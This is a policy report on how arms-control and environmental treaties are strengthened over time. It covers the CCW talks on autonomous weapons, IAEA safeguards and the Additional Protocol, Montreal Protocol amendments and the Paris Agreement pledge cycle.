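The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. Governments arrived with very different proposals. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

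| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Adopted decision** | A document whose legal status remains open | 2028 | 10 a year |

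The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology changed, and that countries could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians. Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Their opposition prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The official document doesn't name the objectors.

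The decision is a small advance. The group may now write a complete text instead of listing elements, and it must recommend in its 2028 report whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The conference also failed to adopt its agenda and rules of procedure.

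Most governments wanted to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted those that favoured a binding agreement or were open to one. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China was among nine countries that abstained.

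CCW members can choose which protocols to join, but adopting a new protocol requires consensus, so any member can block it. The United States and Russia have reason to block a protocol even though they could decline to join it, because it could still create expectations about how a responsible army behaves, influence their allies and make some weapons harder to sell.

Supporters of a ban could leave the CCW's talks and negotiate elsewhere, as campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions did. Countries with well-armed neighbours have the strongest case against doing so. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules needed the participation of countries with advanced technology, and 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan while leaving the weapons around it unregulated. The recent departures from the Ottawa Convention give that worry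 more weight.

The expert group next meets in March 2027. If it recommends a protocol in 2028 and the parties agree, the protocol will enter into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. The laser protocol took almost three years from adoption to entry into force, and at that pace rules on autonomous weapons would take effect in the second half of 2031. The United States accepted the laser protocol more than thirteen years after its adoption.

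## Nuclear inspections: voluntary offers and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear treaties provide for inspections, unlike the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nearly every country lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit its nuclear material and visit the places that hold it. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to reveal whether a government is diverting material from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

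Most countries must accept a basic set of checks, and since 1997 they have been able to opt into a stricter set, the Additional Protocol. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to offer for inspection.

### Three layers of inspection

The oldest agreements cover single facilities. A country that bought a reactor in the 1960s typically had to accept inspection of that reactor and its fuel, but not of its other facilities. The IAEA's standard rules for such agreements date from 1965, with extensions in 1966 and 1968, and appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). They now matter mainly for India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In Israel, inspectors visit a small research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona,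 where most experts believe Israel made the plutonium for its bombs.

The NPT, in force since 1970, added the second layer of safeguards. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. This legally includes material the government hides, but inspectors spent their first two decades checking the material that governments had declared.

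The Additional Protocol is the optional third layer. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), it aims to give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Non-nuclear states that adopt it must accept all its measures, but the five nuclear powers and the countries outside the NPT can choose which ones to accept.

| Agreement | Who has one | What inspectors can check |
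|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan | The plants and materials that the agreement names |
| Comprehensive | About 185 countries | All nuclear material in peaceful use, mostly at declared sites |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Civilian sites that the country lists and the IAEA then selects |
| Additional Protocol | 146 countries, on top of one of the above | Wider information and more places, to look for undeclared work |

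### What the nuclear powers offered

The NPT requires no inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states. During negotiations in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others with growing nuclear industries complained that this was unfair to their companies. They argued that inspectors would interrupt work at their plants and might leak trade secrets, while their American and British competitors would face none of this.

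President Lyndon Johnson answered in December 1967 by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer within days. The British nuclear regulator (ONR) still gives the same reason in *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, which describes the aim as allaying fears of commercial disadvantage.

The American agreement took effect only in 1980, followed by those of France in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989. West Germany had joined the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before inspectors had visited any American plant under the offer, so the promise of equal treatment may have mattered more to them than the inspections.

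Under a voluntary offer, a government lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA picks a few of them. The United States and the United Kingdom list essentially their whole civilian industries, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. The other three nuclear-weapon states offer less. All five leave out their weapons plants, so governments are choosing which actors and sites to open to inspection. For example, an enrichment plant that supplies power stations may be open to inspectors while a similar one that supplies the navy is closed. The Council of Europe's AI convention makes much the same distinction by exempting national security, and there too each government mostly decides for itself what the exemption covers.

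The IAEA inspects very few of the listed sites. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has put more than 250 of the facilities it licenses on the list since the agreement began, and the IAEA has inspected twelve of them, or fewer than 5 per cent. Four currently send the IAEA their accounts of nuclear material. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC, also counts government sites and reports more than 700 inspections since 1981 at about 20 of roughly 300 listed facilities, a slightly higher share. Across all five countries, the IAEA had selected just ten facilities in 2024, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

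The IAEA has sensible reasons to inspect so few American sites. Its members share the cost of inspections, and they learn very little from visiting a power station in Illinois when the United States may lawfully make bombs elsewhere. But with so few inspections, the original complaint was only partly addressed in practice. A Japanese fuel company hosts inspectors all year, while its American competitor has to be ready for inspection but will probably never be inspected.

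### Iraq's secret programme and the protocol of 1997

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive agreement. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found its declared material in order. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

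A second case followed in 1992, when the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA began a review of its methods in 1993. It could make some improvements under the existing agreements, but others needed new legal rights, which each country had to consent to. The IAEA's board, a group of member governments, approved a model text for the Additional Protocol in May 1997.

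Suppose a country has one declared reactor and is secretly making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a workshop in another city. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors count the fuel at the reactor, find it all there and go home. Under the protocol, the government must also report several other things:

- uranium mines
- research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material
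- the purpose of every building on a nuclear site
- the manufacture of centrifuge parts
- exports of specialised equipment, and imports if the IAEA asks

A government can leave a workshop out of its report to the IAEA, but satellite images or a foreign supplier's export records may contradict the report. The IAEA can ask for access, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloths and send these to a laboratory that can identify microscopic particles of enriched uranium. The country may cover commercially sensitive equipment. Inspectors can't force their way in if it refuses access, but a refusal goes to the IAEA's board and is hard to explain away.

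The wider declarations can reveal new information, as they did in South Korea. The country brought the protocol into force in February 2004 and within months told the IAEA that some of its scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in undeclared experiments four years earlier. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but the IAEA's ordinary inspections had missed the experiments.

### Who accepted the protocol, and when

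Australia was the first country to bring the Additional Protocol into force, on 12 December 1997, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). The table in that document includes the nuclear-weapon states and India.

| Date | Countries with the protocol in force | Average added per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 18 | – |
| End of 2004 | 62 | 11 |
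| End of 2010 | 104 | 7 |
| End of 2015 | 127 | 5 |
| End of 2020 | 136 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 146 | 2 |

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) has the last full official count, with the Additional Protocol in force in 144 countries at the end of June 2025, 138 of which had comprehensive agreements. Guinea and Somalia have joined since. A June 2026 statement by Japan's mission in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)* (2026), puts the number of countries with both at 140, about 76 per cent of those with comprehensive agreements.

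Most of these are upgrades by states that already had a comprehensive agreement. Afghanistan had one from 1978 and accepted the protocol in 2005. Albania had one from 1988, and its protocol took effect in 2010. A minority, such as Angola, Timor-Leste, Guinea and Somalia, accepted both at once. About a hundred existing members of the inspection system have thus accepted more of it through the protocol, whereas the Budapest Convention has grown mainly through new parties. The annual totals have never fallen.

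The protocol cost many of these countries very little. More than half of the countries with comprehensive agreements have so little nuclear material that they qualify for a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement that suspends most routine inspections. By the IAEA's count there were 99 of them in mid-2025, out of 183. For a country with a few hospital sources and no reactor, the extra declarations are mostly a matter of paperwork. (Even paperwork can take a while. The board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, Algeria signed it in 2018, and it had still not taken effect at the end of 2024.)

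### What moved governments

EU countries share a nuclear authority, Euratom, and the protocols of all fifteen members at the time took effect on 30 April 2004. This was the largest single increase in the number of countries with a protocol in force, and it accounted for a third of the countries added between 2000 and 2004. But acting together delayed the keener members. Austria signed in September 1998 and then waited more than five years for the others.

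Nuclear suppliers have also pressed countries to adopt the protocol. Australia, a major uranium exporter, has required it of customers without nuclear weapons since 2005. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most of the trade, agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to countries with the protocol in force. But it accepted a regional inspection system as a temporary substitute, an exception meant for Argentina and Brazil.

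Bilateral deals have had clearer effects because both sides know what they are trading. The United Arab Emirates accepted the protocol in 2010 as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, then built four large reactors. India accepted a much narrower version in 2014, after a deal that reopened its access to foreign reactors and fuel. India had promised to separate its civilian and military plants and put the civilian ones under inspection.

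The United States has since asked for less, signing a cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 that doesn't require the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that other measures under preparation would come close to the protocol. Inspectors could visit with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. This would improve on a normal inspection but wouldn't have found Iraq's secret programme. The agreement also makes it harder for a supplier to require the protocol as a condition of supply, since the next buyer can point to the Saudi terms.

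The IAEA can itself reward a country that has both agreements by reducing routine inspections. It must first reach the "broader conclusion", a finding that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. JAEA reports that 71 of the 75 countries with this conclusion in 2024 were under the streamlined system. Japan has received the conclusion every year since 2004 and describes itself as a model state.

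For most countries the reward comes slowly or is small. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 countries in 2025, the same number as in 2024, and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). A small country with no reactor has few inspections to reduce. The conclusion probably matters most to countries with large nuclear industries, which save money and can show customers and neighbours a clean record.

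In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original small quantities protocol was too weak and asked countries to switch to a stricter text, but many were slow to do so. In its results for 2024, the IAEA stopped drawing any conclusion about countries that still used the old text. In the year to June 2025, six countries amended or gave up their old protocols, leaving thirteen that had not. It is too early to tell how well withholding conclusions works, but it costs the IAEA nothing and requires no treaty renegotiation.

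### Brazil, Argentina and the case for disarmament first

In mid-2025, 45 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. Argentina and Brazil are the most instructive of these cases, because both have advanced nuclear industries and neither is under serious suspicion today.

Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Their comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1994, builds on this system. They argue that neighbours with this much access to each other's plants have less need of the Additional Protocol. The argument is reasonable but limited, because the joint inspectors also mostly check declared material.

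Brazil has commercial and military reasons as well. It designed its own centrifuges, and in 2004 it kept inspectors from seeing them fully at its Resende enrichment plant until the two sides compromised. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Argentina has objected less in principle, but accepting the protocol alone would strain a system that depends on the two countries having the same obligations.

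Brazil's political objection is the one other governments share. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting additions to the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Under the treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons, and in return the five that had them promised to negotiate towards getting rid of theirs. On this view, the five have not kept that promise and should not ask the others for more. The argument has some force, since the NPT's review conferences ended without agreement in 2015, 2022 and 2026, as Inter Press Service reports, and the five have never offered inspectors access to their warheads.

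Brazil also opposes turning the protocol, a voluntary measure, into a standard, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Japan and the EU call the protocol and the safeguards agreement it supplements the "current verification standard", and Australia uses similar language. The final document of the 2022 review conference, which was not adopted, included both positions. It described concluding a protocol as each state's sovereign decision and a protocol in force as a legal obligation.

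Supporters of the protocol reply that inspections protect a country's neighbours first, and that withholding them puts little pressure on Washington or Moscow. Almost thirty years of refusals have produced no visible concession on warheads. A government can evidently care about disarmament without holding out. South Africa dismantled its own bombs and has long pressed the nuclear powers to disarm, yet it accepted the protocol in 2002 and wants every country to do so. Brazil has lost little by holding out, because the suppliers' exception lets it keep trading.

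### Iran accepts, stops and starts again

Iran has never ratified the protocol, but it has twice begun applying it and later stopped. It has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. European governments then pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections.

| Date | Step | Direction |
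|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | Signs the protocol and applies it without ratifying | Upgrade |
| February 2006 | Stops applying it | Downgrade |
| January 2016 | Applies it again under the 2015 nuclear deal | Upgrade |
| February 2021 | Stops again | Downgrade |
| July 2025 | Suspends cooperation with the IAEA by law | Downgrade |
| September 2025 | Agrees in Cairo on steps to resume inspections | Partial upgrade |
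| November 2025 | Ends the Cairo agreement | Downgrade |

Iran first stopped applying the Additional Protocol just after the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council. It stopped again after almost three years of American sanctions. The United States had left the 2015 deal in 2018, and Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering an end to the extra inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Both times, Iran had accepted the protocol as part of a bargain and dropped it when it concluded that the other side had not kept its part.

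The Additional Protocol allows a government to apply it provisionally before ratifying it. The 2015 nuclear deal did not require Iran to seek ratification until 2023, eight years after the deal was adopted. Provisional application gave inspectors access much sooner than a vote in parliament would have, but it also made it easy for Iran to stop applying the protocol. The IAEA's list of protocols recorded Iran as a signatory in 2004, 2010, 2018 and 2024, although inspectors had the protocol's extra rights only in 2004 and 2018.

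The 2021 halt limited what inspectors could see long before Iran was bombed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges when the halt began, so the agency can't say how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. In June 2025 it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen. They were due to visit on the day Israel attacked, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

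On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its comprehensive agreement over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Grossi told the board in November 2025 that they had since returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The IAEA stopped its checks in Iran again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026.

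An interim peace accord in June 2026 raised hopes that inspectors would return. Grossi said the accord required inspections, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Since the February attacks, inspectors have reported visits only to the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. Before the first war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA should check such material every month but has not been able to for more than a year.

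Iran blames the attacks for the halt in inspections at its bombed nuclear sites. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American military threats, and it complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador told the agency's board that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

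If Iran expects more air strikes like those of June 2025, it has good reason to worry about who might learn where its uranium is. But the attacks can't explain why it stopped applying the Additional Protocol four years earlier, and they don't release it from its comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the IAEA says no country can suspend.

Leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice, would end that agreement. Members of Iran's parliament have drafted several bills to leave the treaty and are waiting for a decision from the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). North Korea is the only country that has ever announced its withdrawal, which it did in 2003.

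### The countries of greatest concern

The countries that have built or sought nuclear weapons outside the recognised five are the ones for which wider inspections would matter most.

| Country | Position on the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|
| South Africa | In force since 2002, after it dismantled its bombs |
| Libya | In force since 2006, after it gave up a secret programme |
| Iraq | In force since 2012, after war and UN inspections ended its programme |
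| India | A limited version in force since 2014, with its weapons plants excluded |
| Iran | Signed in 2003, never in force, not applied since 2021 |
| Israel, Pakistan | None |
| North Korea | None, and no inspectors in the country since 2009 |

The three countries that accepted the full protocol did so after their weapons programmes had ended. The protocol did not persuade them to stop, but it helped them prove that they had, which was useful to their neighbours. None of the countries with nuclear weapons today has let inspectors look for undeclared military work. Many countries have adopted the protocol, but most of them had already decided against nuclear weapons.

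That still has some value. Germany, Japan and South Korea could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, and the protocol gives their neighbours better evidence that they are not doing so. Each country the IAEA can clear also leaves it more time to inspect the others.

A country's refusal to adopt the Additional Protocol is weak evidence on its own that it wants a bomb, because governments have many other reasons to refuse, from protecting trade secrets to anger about disarmament. The IAEA can't give credible assurance that a country without the protocol has no undeclared nuclear material, and it has to say this of Argentina and Brazil as well as Iran.

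## Ozone amendments and climate pledges

The Additional Protocol was a late fix to the nuclear inspection system. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Paris Agreement on climate change had procedures from the start for tightening commitments, because the negotiators expected to need more than they could agree on at first. The parties to the Montreal Protocol negotiate common obligations and keep adding to them, while each government in the Paris Agreement writes its own pledge and is supposed to replace it with a stronger one every five years.

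### Adjustments and amendments

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The original text covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, common in fire extinguishers. It required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the UN.

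The parties can tighten the Montreal Protocol by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment speeds up the cuts in a chemical that is already on the list. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The new schedule normally takes effect six months after the depositary circulates it. It binds every party that has accepted controls on that chemical, including any that voted against the change, without ratification. In 1990 an adjustment replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 another moved the date to 1996.

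Amendments to the Montreal Protocol, which add chemicals or new kinds of duty, are opt-in because they bind only the parties that ratify them. The parties adopt them under a 1985 parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, as the decision printed in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) shows. A country that joins the protocol consents in advance to faster cuts in the chemicals it already covers, but can choose whether to accept controls on new ones.

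The treaty's heading in ChemRadar's *Chemicallawinfo database* lists adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 and amendments at five. (Some sources confuse the two. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* counts the Vienna decisions of 1995 as an amendment, but they were an adjustment.)

### Ratification of the five amendments

The table gives two counts for each amendment. The counts for the first four date from October 2007, in a list republished by the Taiwan government, and December 2014, in the same government's *蒙特婁議定出締約國名單Status of Ratification*. The counts for Kigali date from November 2024 and December 2025.

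| Amendment | Main additions | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | More CFCs, two solvents, a fund for developing countries | 186 of 191 (97%) after 17 years | All 197 within 24 years |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs (the first substitutes for CFCs) and the pesticide methyl bromide | 179 of 191 (94%) after 15 years | All 197 within 22 years |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | 159 of 191 (83%) after 10 years | All 197 within 17 years |
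| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on making and trading HCFCs | 134 of 191 (70%) after 8 years | All 197 within 15 years |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs but warm the climate | 160 of 198 (81%) after 8 years | 172 of 198 (87%) after 9 years |

All 57 parties to the Montreal Protocol that had not accepted the Beijing Amendment in 2007 had done so by 2014. By comparison, only two parties to the Budapest Convention have withdrawn all their reservations.

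All four figures in the last column run to the same date, and latecomers often accepted everything at once, so the shrinking number of years doesn't show that countries ratified each amendment faster than the one before. Afghanistan, for example, joined the parent treaty, the protocol and all four amendments on a single day in June 2004. Other countries were slow to ratify. The UN Treaty Collection shows that Zambia ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in October 2007, more than 13 years after the United States did in March 1994.

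It is fairer to compare the amendments at the same age, and after eight years 70 per cent of parties had accepted Beijing and 81 per cent had accepted Kigali. The official count for Kigali rose from 155 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023) to 160 in *Decision XXXVI/21* (2024) and 169 in *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). The Dutch government's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists ratifications by Mauritania, Azerbaijan and Malta in the following weeks, bringing the total to 172. The Ozone Secretariat had urged the remaining parties to ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October 2026. Meeting that deadline would have required 26 more ratifications in under ten months, whereas the previous 12 had taken more than a year.

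### Money, time and substitutes

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 and had not caused the damage, so they had little reason to join a treaty that would make their first refrigerators more expensive. China and India refused to join without financial help. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. A developing country generally has to ratify the Kigali Amendment before the fund will pay for its HFC projects.

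Poorer countries also got more time. The original protocol gave them ten extra years, and Kigali has three timetables. Developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India, Pakistan and the Gulf states will follow in 2028. An industry page, *Kigali Amendment*, describes a review that could give this last group two more years if their cooling industries grow fast enough.

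Some very hot countries can also delay their first limits by four years. No country had made full use of this exemption by the end of 2025, according to IIR's *Looking back on 2025*. Governments may have wanted the delay as insurance.

Substitutes made the controls on CFCs affordable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could also sell the replacements. It dropped its opposition to international controls in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Electronics firms found that they could clean many circuit boards with water-based products or stop cleaning them.

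### The price of staying outside the Beijing Amendment

The protocol also restricts trade with non-parties. A country that hasn't accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it belongs to the protocol. The Beijing Amendment extended this rule to HCFCs, but the parties postponed it for developing countries until January 2013, when those countries' own limits began.

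Suppose a small developing country imports 400 tonnes a year of HCFC-22, then the usual refrigerant in room air conditioners, and makes none itself. If it accepts the amendments, it must freeze consumption at 400 tonnes in 2013 and cut it to 360 tonnes in 2015, with help from the fund. If it stays out, parties may not sell it any HCFC-22 from 2013, and its technicians can't refill the air conditioners people already own.

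| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from parties, 2013 | 400 tonnes | None |
| Legal imports from parties, 2015 | 360 tonnes | None |

There was one way around the ban. A country could keep trading if it gave the parties data showing that it complied with the controls anyway, but then it carried the burden of the amendment without the benefits of joining. The ban also became harsher with every ratification, because an outsider could trade freely only with other outsiders, and by 2014 there were none left. (Nuclear suppliers have tried something similar with inspections, but left an exception for Argentina and Brazil.)

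The same threat of a trade ban can't fully explain Kigali's progress. Its ban on trade in HFCs with non-parties begins only in 2033, yet it has gained parties faster than Beijing did. Governments may be planning ahead, but money and the availability of substitutes probably matter more for now.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets for developed countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris negotiators let each government write its own pledge, formally called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). A party must file an NDC every five years and take domestic measures towards it, but the treaty does not legally require the party to reach its target.

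Tightening depends on a five-year cycle in which the parties review their collective progress in a "global stocktake" and then prepare new pledges. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, calls this "review and ratchet" and explains that governments knew in 2015 that their first pledges were far too weak and hoped later rounds would close the gap. Article 4 says that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", which each government judges for itself.

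Lawyers disagree about whether a government may weaken its pledge. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement lets a party adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Some lawyers read this as allowing only stronger pledges, since the phrase would otherwise have no purpose. Others read it as encouraging stronger pledges without banning weaker ones, and point out that the drafters wrote that pledges "will" progress instead of "shall". In 2017, officials in the first Trump administration argued over whether the United States could stay in the agreement with a weaker target. Some of the American diplomats who had negotiated the text said it could.

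A July 2025 advisory opinion from the World Court strengthened the first reading. The court found that governments do not have unlimited discretion over their pledges and that successive pledges must become more demanding. The opinion isn't binding, and the Paris Agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

A government can also weaken a pledge without appearing to. In 2020 Brazil kept its target of cutting emissions 43 per cent from 2005 but raised its estimate of what it had emitted that year, so the same percentage cut allowed it to emit more. It reversed the effect in 2023.

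### The pledges due in 2025

The third round of pledges, with targets for 2035, was due on 10 February 2025.

| Date | Parties that had filed | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 | 7% |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 33% |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 66% |
| August 2026 | 154 | 79% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86% |

The first figure comes from Dunne, who also found that only five countries had met the equivalent deadline in 2020. The next two come from the *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) by the UN's climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, and from the UN's development programme, the UNDP. The August count comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The last figure is in the COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye.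 Most governments evidently accept that they must file a pledge but ignore the deadline.

It is harder to say how many pledges were stronger. Nearly all the new targets for 2035 go beyond the old ones for 2030, but because they cover a later year, a country can pass that test by continuing to cut emissions at the same slow rate. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, compared old and new targets in an analysis updated in November 2025 (WRI, 2025).

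| Party | Target for 2030 | Target for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 68% below 1990 | 81% below 1990 |
| European Union | 55% below 1990 | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 |
| Japan | 46% below 2013 | 60% below 2013 |
| Canada | 40–45% below 2005 | 45–50% below 2005 |
| South Africa | 350–420 million tonnes | 320–380 million tonnes |

The 2035 climate pledges of Canada, South Africa and Britain all count as progression from their 2030 pledges. But Canada could cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, make no further progress for five years and still meet both targets. South Africa's target ranges also overlap, so it could emit 380 million tonnes in both years. Britain has to cut by another 13 percentage points between 2030 and 2035.

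Governments could also have strengthened their existing targets for 2030, as earlier UN decisions had urged. WRI found that only 15 of 108 countries had done so, among them Ethiopia, Nepal and Montenegro. None of the 15 was a wealthy country with high emissions. In a slightly earlier UN count, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, 13 countries had strengthened their targets, and together they produce less than 1 per cent of global emissions.

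Assessments of the pledges' quality are more favourable. UNFCCC found that 89 per cent of the first 64 parties to file had set economy-wide targets, up from 81 per cent in their previous pledges. China set its first absolute reduction target covering all greenhouse gases. UNDP calls the new pledges "stronger than ever", and the NDC Partnership's *How Countries Strengthened Their NDCs in the 2025 Cycle* reports progress in 54 of them, with the largest improvements in how governments drafted them. Better consultation may make a target easier to carry out, but it doesn't make the target stricter. UNDP and the NDC Partnership also help countries write their pledges, so they are partly assessing their own work.

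The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) converts pledges and policies into expected warming by 2100.

| UNEP report | If countries keep their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the round | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025, during the round | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026, with most pledges filed | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The apparent improvement in 2025 was mostly illusory. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of it to changes in method and warned that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 outlook, reported in the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), was back at the lower end of the range from before the round of pledges. The withdrawal explains only part of that reversal, and small changes between editions are unreliable because data and methods differ.

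The new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The least demanding path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45 per cent cut. Even the path that stays below 2°C requires 24 per cent, according to the UNEP summary republished as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

### The United States leaves twice

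The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal notices for its first three years and requires a year's notice after that. President Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020. President Joe Biden rejoined three months later, on 30 days' notice. The United States then promised to cut emissions 50–52 per cent from the 2005 level by 2030, and in December 2024 it promised a 61–66 per cent cut by 2035. Trump started a second withdrawal in January 2025. It took effect a year later and ended both commitments.

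The direct effect on projected warming is small because other countries produce most of the world's emissions. The research group Climate Action Tracker puts it at 0.06–0.07°C in the *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Other countries did not rush to follow the United States out of the agreement, which still had 194 parties in March 2026. The effect on other governments' ambition is harder to measure. Australia delayed its pledge until after an election, partly because of uncertainty about American policy.

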